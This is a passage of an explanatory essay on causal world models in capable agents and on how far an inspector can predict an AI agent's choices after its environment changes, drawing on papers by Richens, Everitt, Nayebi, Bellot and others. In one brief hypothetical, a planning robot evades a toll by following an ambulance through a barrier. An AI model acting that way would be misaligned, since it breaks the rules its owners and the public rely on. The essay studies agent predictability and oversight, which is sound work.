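| Weather | Robot switches at | Jam probability, perfect robot | Up to 1 minute lost | Up to 2 minutes lost |
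|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 16.7% | 20.0% | 16.0–24.0% | 12.0–28.0% |
| Dry | 25.0% | 11.1% | 6.7–15.6% | 2.2–20.0% |
| No interference | 21.9% | 14.7% | 10.4–18.9% | 6.1–23.2% |

If the robot is allowed to lose two minutes, the ranges for rainy and dry days overlap, and the inspector can no longer tell whether rain affects traffic. Richens and Everitt likewise found that weak causal links disappear from the recovered model as the regret bound loosens.

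Most robots change their surroundings. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and uses tools.

### Long goals in an unchanging environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose goals vary while the environment stays the same. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed by carrying out each step of a repair or by finding an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent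 must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

The proof again looks for a switching point. Suppose customers at one address answer the bell 70% of the time. The delivery robot has to ring on 20 separate visits, and must first commit to one of two outcomes: at most r answers, or more than r. A perfect robot bets on more than r as long as r is 13 or lower, and on at most r from 14 upwards. The inspector divides 14 by 20 and gets 0.7. For an imperfect agent, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

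√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7 and an agent whose success rate is within 10% of the best agent's, the error is at most 0.16 at a depth of 20 and 0.05 at a depth of 200. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must contain a model with an error of at most about 0.05 if it maintains that success rate up to a depth of 2,000.

Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the possible error at a depth of 200 is also about 0.01, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. This gap is serious because a shift can make a rare event common.

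A short-sighted agent, whose goals all concern the next step, needs no such model because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, a robot that has to reach a customer immediately needs to know that customers answer the bell more often than the phone, but not how often they answer either. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no limits on the transition probabilities, which are the chances that each action leads from one state to another.

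The method was also tested on agents that broke its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee of the recovered model's accuracy. The model's average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

Achieving many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than coping with many shifts. Suppose accidents and jams tend to occur in the same hour. To plan well in an unchanged city, a robot needs to know only how often each combination of accidents and jams follows each of its actions. Those frequencies could be the same whether accidents cause jams or jams cause accidents. But if the city begins to clear accidents faster, jams should decrease only if accidents were causing them. Completing long and varied tasks in one environment therefore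 doesn't show that an agent has the causal knowledge to cope with a changed one.

### Hidden states and average performance

Three papers from 2026 change some of these assumptions. *General agents contain world models* assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions but requires δ to be below one half. With a looser bound, an agent could make every choice by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

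Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive because it applies even if all states look the same to the agent. The proof uses goals for which the agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it bets on which outcome is more likely. After that, it can wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden environment. Goals of that kind seem closer to what people give real agents, so the extension supports weaker conclusions about hidden causes than its title suggests.

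*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to perform well only on average. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a series of actions. If the event has a probability of 80%, an agent that makes the wrong bet a tenth of the time succeeds 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less often than if it always made the right bet. An agent whose average shortfall, or regret, is low can therefore make only a few wrong bets, except when the odds are close to even.

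These bets show only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely. A robot that thinks a jam is 60% likely bets the same way as one that thinks it is 90% likely. Nayebi proves that when part of the state is hidden, even perfect answers to every such bet may not determine the probabilities. The inspector can solve this by letting the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds, and again looking for the point where the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most five percentage points.

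Even if the inspector recovers every transition probability exactly, some causal questions can't be answered from them. Suppose the robot is late half the time by either route. In one city, bad luck delays it whichever route it takes. In another, luck decides which of the two routes is slow that day. If the robot took the bridge and was late, it would also have been late by the road in the first city, but not in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both cities, so an accident investigator cannot tell from them whether the robot's choice made it late.

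The behaviour of an agent with only one goal contains little information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best decision rule for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits, just enough to specify one action for each state, while the environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

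### What the theorems assume

These theorems all assume an agent that already performs well, and none implies that training will produce one. They do imply that an agent without an accurate model must do badly under some shift or at some goal. The transformers trained on Manhattan's shortest routes fit this prediction, since they had poor internal maps and failed after detours.

No developer could check directly that a complex agent meets Richens and Everitt's condition. If an environment has 20 yes-or-no variables, and a tester can set each one to yes, set it to no or leave it alone, there are about 3.5 billion combinations to try, before counting mixtures. An agent may pass a few dozen tests without causal knowledge, much as predictors that used non-causal inputs did better than causal ones on Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks.

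The training data may also leave the causal structure undetermined. Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to new environments involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. This is the identification problem from the coffee market, and a larger network does not solve it. To predict sales correctly under every price control, an agent would need information that the weekly record lacks, such as the results of an experiment or an assumption its designers built in.

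The recovered model includes only the variables the inspector includes. The theorem doesn't cover shifts that change the agent's utility, change which cases the agent encounters, or add new variables, such as permits for the bridge.

Richens and Everitt's agent is also told exactly which shift has occurred. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to find this out through their own senses. Richens and Everitt reply that announced shifts are easier to handle, so an agent facing unannounced shifts needs to know everything it would need for announced ones. That is correct, but an agent with a perfect causal model may still fail to notice a shift. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent designed for this problem, which explicitly tracks how likely each state is and how likely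 each shift is to have happened. Nayebi proves that a capable agent needs something similar in its memory when two regimes currently look alike but require opposite bets. As with Lucas's households, an inspector then has to know these beliefs to forecast the agent's choices.

### Is the model only a redescription?

The same forum post calls the term "world model" misleading. Its author would reserve the term for a distinct part of an agent's thinking that represents the world and that the agent consults, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. The post compares it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that people whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms act as if they maximised expected utility, even if they have never calculated a utility.

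To illustrate the post's idea with the bridge example, suppose the robot stores only a list of thresholds, which makes it a habit agent. It leaves the bridge when the chance of a checkpoint exceeds 1/6 on a wet day or 1/4 on a dry day. The list does not include the probability of a jam, but the inspector can calculate that probability from the thresholds, and the robot answers all the inspector's questions perfectly.

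In their later paper, Richens and colleagues reply to a similar comparison. They argue that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's can assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts at random, whether or not those beliefs are true, while their own procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities. A robot with the wrong thresholds would lose time, so the right ones must reflect something about the city. However, Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish that an agent uses its model, for example to plan.

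The reply succeeds against the claim that the model is only a redescription, because a list of thresholds that is right under every shift contains information about what causes jams. It doesn't answer the point about use, which matters as soon as something the theorem doesn't cover changes. Suppose roadworks lengthen the road trip from 30 minutes to 40. A planner that knows the probabilities of a jam calculates that it should now switch from the bridge to the road when the chance of a checkpoint reaches 58% on wet days and 62.5% on dry ones. The robot with the list still switches at 1/6 and 1/4, although its list contains enough information to calculate the new thresholds. On a wet day with a 30% chance of a checkpoint, the planner takes the bridge, which averages 33 minutes, and the other robot spends 40 minutes on the road. An inspector who had recovered the same causal model from both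 robots' earlier choices could not have told them apart.

### What a readable model adds

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a world model's prediction contains no information beyond what went into it, so the best decision rule that uses the same inputs directly will do at least as well as one that uses the prediction. This result compares ideal decision rules, and an explicit model may still be easier to learn. But the clearest advantage of an explicit model is that an owner can correct it and an inspector can notice a missing variable before it causes a problem.

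Richens and colleagues hope that developers can extract readable models from capable agents for safety methods that need a world model. For now this would be laborious. By Nayebi's count, the number of test goals grows with the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50, that is around 100,000 goals. With the same depth and number of actions, a map of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections would need about 52,000 times as many. The result would also be a table of transition probabilities, without a separate equation for the toll that an owner could replace.

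Extraction may be more useful for finding out what an agent believes. If the inspector assumes that the agent acts almost optimally by its own model, the procedure returns that model, even if it is wrong. The agent's own model is closer to what somebody needs to predict its choices, but the assumption excludes agents that have an accurate model and lose track of their current state in it.

The theorems show that an agent that performs well under every shift in a broad family has causal knowledge of the variables involved. It is still unknown whether anyone can read that knowledge and whether the agent will use it when something else changes. We can therefore replace the distinction between structural and correlational agents with one between explicit and implicit models only where someone has established such broad competence. Elsewhere, an agent whose model can't be read may have learned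 the causes or only a correlation that has held so far. Reading an explicit model is one of the few ways to find out which before the environment changes.

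## What it means for an agent's behaviour to stay predictable

"Predictable behaviour" can mean any of four things after an agent's environment changes: its world model stays accurate, it still performs well by its owner's standards, its decision rule stays the same, or an observer can forecast what it will do. An agent can have some of these properties without the others. For example, suppose an inspector reads a delivery robot's world model and finds that it correctly represents what determines the cost of a trip. If the city then introduces a toll and the robot learns the amount, the inspector can expect the model to stay accurate, but can't conclude from this that the other three properties will hold.

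### Three robots and a toll

Suppose the bridge takes 30 minutes, the long road takes 40, and both are free. Every morning, three robots leave the same depot and take the bridge. One is a habit agent, which follows a stored rule to take the bridge and doesn't consult a model. The other two are planners with the same accurate model of the city but different goals. The cost planner minimises time plus fees, counting £1 as 10 minutes, as its owner does. The time planner looks only for the fastest route.

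Then the city starts charging £2 for the bridge, and both planners learn this immediately. For the cost planner, the bridge is now as bad as 50 minutes of driving, so it takes the road. The time planner still compares 30 minutes with 40 and stays on the bridge. The habit agent stays there too.

The table also includes a cost planner that has no information about the toll. The cost to the owner counts each pound as 10 minutes, so the lowest possible cost is 40.

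| Robot | Is its model accurate? | Cost to the owner, in minutes | Same route as before? | Does a forecast from past routes work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost planner | Yes | 40 | No | No |
| Cost planner that has not heard of the toll | No | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Time planner | Yes | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Habit agent | It has no model | 50 | Yes | Yes |

Only one robot still serves its owner well after the toll, and it is the one whose route the inspector mispredicts by extrapolating from the past. All four robots behaved identically before the toll, so the inspector could not have worked out which one would leave the bridge, even from ten thousand mornings of records. A robot can also perform well with an inaccurate model. For example, a cost planner whose model wrongly puts the toll at £5 still takes the road, which is the right choice.

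Whether the cost planner's decision rule has changed depends on what counts as an observation. If the toll counts, the rule was always "take the bridge if the toll is below £1", and only the toll changed. If the rule covers only what the robot saw on ordinary mornings, such as the hour and the delivery address, the rule has changed from taking the bridge to taking the road. Either way, the inspector's record contains only mornings when the toll was zero. But an inspector who thinks of the toll in advance can enter different amounts into a copy of the robot and see at what toll it switches to the road.

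### Close decisions

With a toll of £1, the cost planner scores both routes at 40 minutes, so a tiny error in its model determines which one it takes. Suppose its estimate of the bridge time is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one minute. It then takes the bridge 50% of the time at £1, 16% at £1.10, 2% at £1.20, and almost never at £2.

The inspector's own uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose the inspector knows only that the robot counts £1 as 8 to 12 minutes. The inspector can still forecast the robot's route when the toll is £2, because the bridge counts as 46 to 54 minutes. When the toll is £1, the bridge counts as 38 to 42 minutes, and the inspector can't tell which route the robot will take. An accurate model therefore makes a planner easy to forecast only when one option is better by more than the combined errors of the robot and the inspector.

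How the robot decides a near-tie hardly matters to its owner but may matter a lot to people who live along the long road. If two hundred robots run on the same model, they share its errors, so a one-minute mistake could send all of them past the same houses.

Features irrelevant to the goal can also affect an agent's choice between similarly good options. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in simple grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal. Other grids contained a key that opened nothing, and one of these offered two equally short paths, only one of which had the key. These useless keys systematically influenced the agent. The paper's tentative explanation is that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who knew only the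 map and the stated goal would not have predicted this influence.

### The inspector in the economist's position

With the cost planner, the inspector faces the same problem as the econometrician whose spending equation failed in Lucas's example. An agent that acts on a good structural model will change its decision rule whenever a shift changes which action is best, and this change makes forecasts fitted to its past behaviour fail. As in Lucas's remedy, the inspector has to work out the agent's new best action from its goal, model and expectations.

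Simulations can hide this problem. According to *ADAGE* (2025), models that simulate many interacting agents are open to the Lucas critique if the agents' behaviour is fixed. A city that tested its toll on simulated robots that only repeat their recorded routes would conclude that the toll had no effect on robot traffic. *ADAGE* instead lets the simulated agents learn new behaviour as their environment changes.

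*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different decision rule if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. The mouse therefore has a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting the cheese if it goes right, and a 30% chance if it goes left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, it should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips to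 the opposite side 75% of the time. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should go right again, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had not noticed either change.

The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before an agent chooses its decision rule from changes made afterwards, when the agent still follows the old rule. The cost planner that has no information about the toll still follows its old rule, so an inspector forecasting its route needs to know when it will receive that information.

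Kenton and colleagues also identify a problem with including an agent in a structural model. If the inspector's model of the city has an equation for the cost planner's usual route, replacing the toll equation makes the route equation wrong too. Many causal methods in machine learning assume that mechanisms are independent, and Kenton and colleagues show that an agent's decision rule violates this assumption. They handle this by adding arrows to the agent's decision rule from the mechanisms the agent responds to. This is essentially Lucas's argument in the notation of structural causal models. Even if the rest of the model is perfect, the inspector can't assume that the robot's decision rule will stay fixed when the city changes.

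### Who does the adapting

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody converted the heater into a cooler. But designers who had known about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would produce a different decision rule, but the finished network usually keeps its rule if its environment changes.

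The habit agent will stay on the bridge tomorrow, but if its owner complains about the tolls, the manufacturer may retrain it, and it will leave the bridge after the software update. A regulator who wants to predict where it will drive next year therefore has to predict the manufacturer's decisions too. A trained network can also change its actions without further training. For example, a language model can read about the toll in its instructions and choose another route.

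A robot may also keep learning while it works. In the simplest version, called model-free learning, it stores a typical cost for each route and adjusts it after every trip. Suppose the robot moves the stored cost a tenth of the way towards the latest one and always takes the route with the lower figure. After the £2 toll, the stored cost of the bridge rises from 30 to 32, then to 33.8, and after n trips to

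50 − 20 × 0.9ⁿ

It passes 40 after seven trips, and the robot switches to the road. With a toll of £1.10, the switch takes 23 trips. An inspector who watched for two weeks might therefore mistake this robot for one with a fixed habit. If the city later abolished the toll, the robot would never find out, because it would no longer be using the bridge.

Shi (2021), in *Can an AI agent hit a moving target?*, found a similar delay in a simulated economy. The agents used deep reinforcement learning to learn how much to consume and how much money to hold. When the money supply then began to grow faster, they changed their behaviour only after many periods, and did badly in the meantime. Agents that experimented more adjusted sooner, as did agents that had already experienced a structural change. To predict when such an agent will adjust, an observer needs to know its objective, how it learns and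 what it has experienced.

### Telling habits from plans

As *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes, the same action can come from a habit, a goal or both, so it is hard to tell which from behaviour alone. Psychologists have a standard test for telling habits from goals, called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward less attractive, and see whether the animal still works for it.

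Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats were tested with the lever again, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. They couldn't have learned this during the test, because the lever no longer produced food. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food, much as the cost planner combines its map with the news about the toll.

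Later experiments found that animals lose this sensitivity after long training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the final stage of training, some mice had two daily sessions and others had seven. Before one test, the mice had unlimited access to the flavour they had worked for, and before another, to the other flavour. The mice with two sessions pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while those with seven pressed about as much in both tests.

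In another test, the drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait. A mouse that never pressed would have received about 180 drinks in the hour. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and received fewer drinks. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, mice with the same long training adapted in both kinds of test. So the mice still had the ability to act on what they knew about the drink after long training, but they did not use it, much as one of the Manhattan transformers did not always act on its accurate map.

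Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, use a model in which animals can both plan and use stored values to explain the effect of training. Planning gives better estimates of an option's value but takes time that the animal could spend earning rewards. The animal therefore plans only if knowing the exact value is likely to gain it more reward, through a better choice, than it loses through the delay. Long training makes the stored values more reliable, so planning helps less. But if two options are about equally good, better estimates could easily change the choice, so the animal keeps planning even after long training. An agent built this way would act out of habit when one option was clearly better and plan when the options were close in value, which is when a planner's choice is hardest to predict.

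### Mistaking a goal for a habit

Researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect of long training in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had spent three days pressing keys for snacks kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas people with one day of training cut back. Three later studies did not find this difference. Most participants in two of them did not cut back at all, and the researchers suggested that the task might create habits within a day.

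Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead of food, so that a devalued reward meant a loss. Among 107 students, far fewer now seemed to act out of habit, and the amount of training made no difference. Apparent habits were more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions and among those for whom the devaluation had been less effective. The two earlier datasets also showed this second pattern. This is good evidence that researchers had mistaken goal-directed behaviour for habits, although it comes from simple tasks in which people had time to think. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three further experiments, in which pressing a key began to make the reward less likely. People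 cut back on pressing just as much after long training as after short training.

An inspector could make the same mistake about the robots. The time planner and the habit agent both stay on the bridge after the toll, but only the habit agent would stay whatever happened there. If roadworks lengthen the bridge trip to 60 minutes, the time planner will move to the road. The inspector could not tell the two apart by their response to the toll because the toll didn't change the travel time. A useful test has to change something relevant to the agent's suspected goal, and the inspector has to check that the agent has information about the change.

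Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a trained machine can be copied exactly. This gives inspectors of AI one advantage over psychologists, because they could show the toll to one copy and not to the other, and repeat the comparison many times to allow for randomness in the copies' choices. But Schulz and Scheuber warn that a language model may simply reproduce the expected response, because its training text describes how people respond to many situations. An agent that has read about devaluation experiments might pass one it recognises and still drive over the bridge out of habit.

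### Whether habits are safer

An inspector who wants to know in advance what a machine will do might prefer a habit agent, because its past behaviour is enough for a forecast, without a theory of its goals. A habit agent also won't devise new strategies, whereas a cost planner might discover that it can avoid the toll by following an ambulance through the barrier. An inspector with a copy of the planner's model and goal could in principle predict this, but only by considering the same possibility.

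However, the same action can have very different results once the environment has changed. If the toll is £t, the habit agent's trip costs its owner 30 + 10t minutes, or 80 minutes at £5. The cost planner's trip never costs more than 40 minutes, as long as its model is right. The inspector can forecast the habit agent's route more easily, but the cost planner's result stays within a narrower range. The mice that kept pressing the lever also behaved as expected from their training, and lost drinks as a result.

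This advantage of planners depends on their goals. The time planner also takes 30 + 10t minutes of its owner's time, even though it has an accurate model and plans perfectly. If an observer cares about something the planner's goal leaves out, such as safety on the long road, competent planning gives no assurance about it.

Habit agents are also less predictable than a rule like "take the bridge" suggests. A trained network has to respond to every possible camera image, and the inspector's record covers only a small fraction of them. For example, the transformers trained on Manhattan's shortest routes became unreliable after a detour. The claim that habit agents are easier to forecast is therefore strongest when the environment has changed but the agent's observations have not. Suppose a flood has weakened the bridge without visibly damaging it. The inspector can be almost certain that the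 habit agent will drive onto it, but that prediction prevents an accident only if somebody knows about the damage and stops the robot.

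## How much past behaviour reveals about future choices

An inspector often can't read an agent's world model or its goal, and has only a record of what the agent did and what happened next. Bellot and colleagues worked out what an inspector can prove from such a record about the agent's choices after the environment shifts. They found that the inspector can sometimes rule out a choice, but often can't prove anything.

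They assume an agent that takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal causal model. The inspector sees the agent's inputs, its decisions and the resulting utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent has also tried every decision at least occasionally. Finally, the agent is grounded, which means that for every decision d its internal model gives the same probabilities as the training environment:

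P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

Here V stands for all the observed variables, and the hat marks the internal model. A grounded agent knows how its decisions turn out in training, but it may be wrong about why. Two grounded agents can therefore expect different results from the same intervention.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the inspector can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better in every internal model that fits the record. They call it strongly predictable if the inspector can rule out all but one.

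### Two models that fit the same patients

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Y is 1 if the patient gets better, and Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is in a certain range. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways that nobody records.

| Patient type | Z | Better with treatment 0? | Better with treatment 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
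| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Suppose the AI is now used for patients who also take a drug that sets Z to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who would have had that blood pressure anyway. But the record doesn't show how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when Z is 1.

An internal model can fill this gap in several ways and still agree with the whole record. In one model, types 3 and 5 get better with treatment 1, and none of the three types gets better with treatment 0. Treatment 1 then works for 80% of all patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In another model, all three types get better with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, so treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The inspector can't tell which model the AI uses, and so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

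Theorem 1 gives the general test. Suppose an intervention fixes Z at the value z, and the agent observes inputs c. For a decision d, let a be the probability in the record of seeing c together with Z = z, m the average utility in those cases, and r the probability that Z takes some other value. Let a′, m′ and r′ be the same figures for a decision d*. The inspector can rule out d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

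m × a / (a + r) > (m′ × a′ + r′) / (a′ + r′)

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility of d across all internal models that fit the record, and the second is the highest expected utility of d* across those models. The terms r and r′ cover the cases in which Z would not have been z without the intervention. The record has no data on these cases, so the test assumes that they all go badly under d and well under d*.

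If the medical AI has no inputs, both denominators equal 1 and the test is short:

treatment 1 minus treatment 0: 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

treatment 0 minus treatment 1: 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both results are negative, so the inspector can't rule out either treatment. Types 1 and 4 put treatment 1 ahead by 0.2, but the other 60% of patients could shift the comparison by up to 0.6 in either direction.

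The inspector can learn more from the record if the intervention sets Z to a value that was already common. Among patients with Z = 1, treatment 1 works for all and treatment 0 for half. If those rates stayed the same but more than two thirds of patients had Z = 1 before the intervention, the inspector could rule out treatment 0. Only treatment 1 would be left, so the AI would be strongly predictable.

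### What narrows the range

Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several environments. Suppose the new intervention will fix both blood pressure and diet, and 40% of patients in the ordinary record already have the values it will set. In a hospital that has already put everyone on that diet, the share might be 70%. Data from this hospital would then cut the unknown share from 60% to 30%. The theorem uses the most informative environment for each side of the comparison, so adding environments never makes the forecast less precise.

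Knowing part of the causal structure also helps. If the inspector knew that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery in the AI's internal model, patients whose blood pressure was set by a drug should respond like patients who had the same blood pressure without it. The AI would then expect success rates of 100% and 50%, and would choose treatment 1. But this forecast is reliable only if the assumption holds, and it is false in both internal models above. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind still gives tighter bounds.

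In Theorem 3, the agent and the inspector know that the mechanism behind Z has changed, but not how. No record of past behaviour, however long, can then rule out any decision. In the medical example, the AI might expect everyone's blood pressure to switch to the opposite value. No patient would then have the blood pressure shown in the record, so the AI could believe that one treatment works for everyone and the other for nobody, or the reverse.

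The inspector regains some knowledge when given information about the shift. Theorem 4 assumes that the agent and the inspector both know how common each combination of inputs is in the new environment. For example, they may know that 90% of patients in an older population have Z = 1, compared with 40% before. For patients with Z = 1, this raises the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage from −1 to −0.55, while the lower bound for treatment 0 stays at −1. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for predictability, so an agent that doesn't meet it may still be predictable.

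An agent's errors widen the range. If the internal model's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of the distance between distributions, the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8 loosen to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent ignores small differences in utility, the inspector can rule out a decision only when another one beats it by more than the largest difference the agent ignores.

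The AI may also have learned a different goal from the one in the record. Suppose it pursues its own notion of health, Y*, which agrees with the recorded Y in at least 90% of cases where Y is 1. The bounds then become −0.64 and −0.82. Their formula, 0.9 × P(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1, can never be positive, so this assumption alone never rules out a treatment. To rule one out, the inspector would also have to know how often the AI counts patients as healthy when the record does not.

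These worst-case results cover every internal model that fits the record, including models that training would hardly ever produce. An inspector who knows what training usually produces may forecast well in practice, without being able to prove it. The theorems for highly capable agents are more optimistic because they assume the inspector can see the agent's choices under many shifts.

### Choices that reveal behaviour but not preferences

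Economists have studied the problem of unknown goals since the 1980s. John Rust's best-known example is a bus company that decides each month whether to replace an engine. Replacement costs money now, while an old engine costs more to run and may cost more later. In a dynamic discrete choice model of this kind, a person or firm picks one of a few options in each period and takes the future into account. The value of option a in state x is

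v_a(x) = payoff now + β × expected value of the next state

where β says how much a payoff in the next period is worth now.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) starts from a result by Rust and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar that choices do not determine the payoffs. With two options and ten mileage bands, the model has 20 payoffs, but the data contain only ten independent choice probabilities. Analysts have to set the other ten payoffs by assumption, even if they know β and the distribution of the random influences on each choice.

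Kalouptsidi and her coauthors illustrate the consequences with a firm that decides whether to be active in a market. Entering costs 9, leaving earns a scrap value of 10, and staying active has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period. One analyst assumes the scrap value is zero, and another assumes the fixed cost is zero. Each then uses the firm's choices to estimate the remaining payoffs.

| Payoff to the firm | True | Analyst assumes no scrap value | Analyst assumes no fixed cost |
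|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entering | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Staying, high demand | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Staying, low demand | −5.33 | −5.83 | 0.17 |

All three columns imply exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a firm with the payoffs in the first column also had to pay 10 at the start of every period in which it was already in the market, and received 9.5 whenever it chose to be active. With β = 0.95, next period's charge of 10 is worth 9.5 today, so each payment cancels the charge that follows it. The firm has no reason to act differently, but its true payoffs are now those in the second column. The third column results from reversing the scheme, so that the firm receives 110 at the start of every period in which it was already in the market and pays 104.5 whenever it chooses to be active.

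Now the government cuts the cost of entry by 10%, from 9 to 8.1. The table shows the firm's behaviour when demand is at its middle level.

| | Chance of entering | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| True result of the subsidy | 90.3% | 69.6% |
| Either analyst, told that entry gets 0.9 cheaper | 90.3% | 69.6% |
| No scrap value, told that entry gets 10% cheaper | 87.3% | 81.4% |
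| No fixed cost, told that entry gets 10% cheaper | 99.8% | 0.4% |

The analysts forecast perfectly if they know the subsidy as an amount, even though their estimated payoffs are wrong. If they know it only as a percentage, they have to apply it to their own estimates of the entry cost. The analyst who assumed no scrap value thinks entering earns 0.5, so a 10% subsidy becomes a small tax in that analyst's forecast. The other analyst thinks the subsidy is worth 11.35.

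Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive a general condition for when such forecasts are possible. Past choices reveal how much better always taking one option would be than always taking another. If a reform adds known amounts to the payoffs, the analyst need only add their present value to this difference to forecast behaviour. The analyst can also forecast behaviour after an option disappears if the effects of the remaining options stay the same. Forecasts generally fail when payoffs change in different proportions, when one group takes on some of another group's payoffs, or when actions begin to lead to different states. The analyst can forecast the response to a new option only if its payoffs and effects are suitable combinations of those of existing options.

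Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can make some of these forecasts possible. In the firm's case, the analysts know how profit depends on demand, so they can predict what the firm will do if demand becomes equally likely to be high, middling or low. Both correctly forecast that the firm's chance of entering when demand is low will rise from 73% to 87%.

The problem also occurs in real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American landowners who decide every year whether to plant crops. A common approach assumes that leaving land unplanted involves no switching costs, but they estimated those costs from land prices and rejected the assumption. The models with and without this assumption gave the same forecast of how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. When the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertiliser tax, one model predicted more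 cropland and the other less.

All this assumes that the analyst knows β. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Rust also showed that choices do not reveal β without further assumptions. Economists often try to infer β from responses to news that affects only future payoffs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) showed that these responses do not always determine a single value. An inspector who wants to know how far ahead an AI agent plans has the same difficulty.

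A range may still be useful when an exact forecast is impossible. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds on behaviour after a reform, much as Bellot and colleagues do for AI agents.

### The same problem in machine learning

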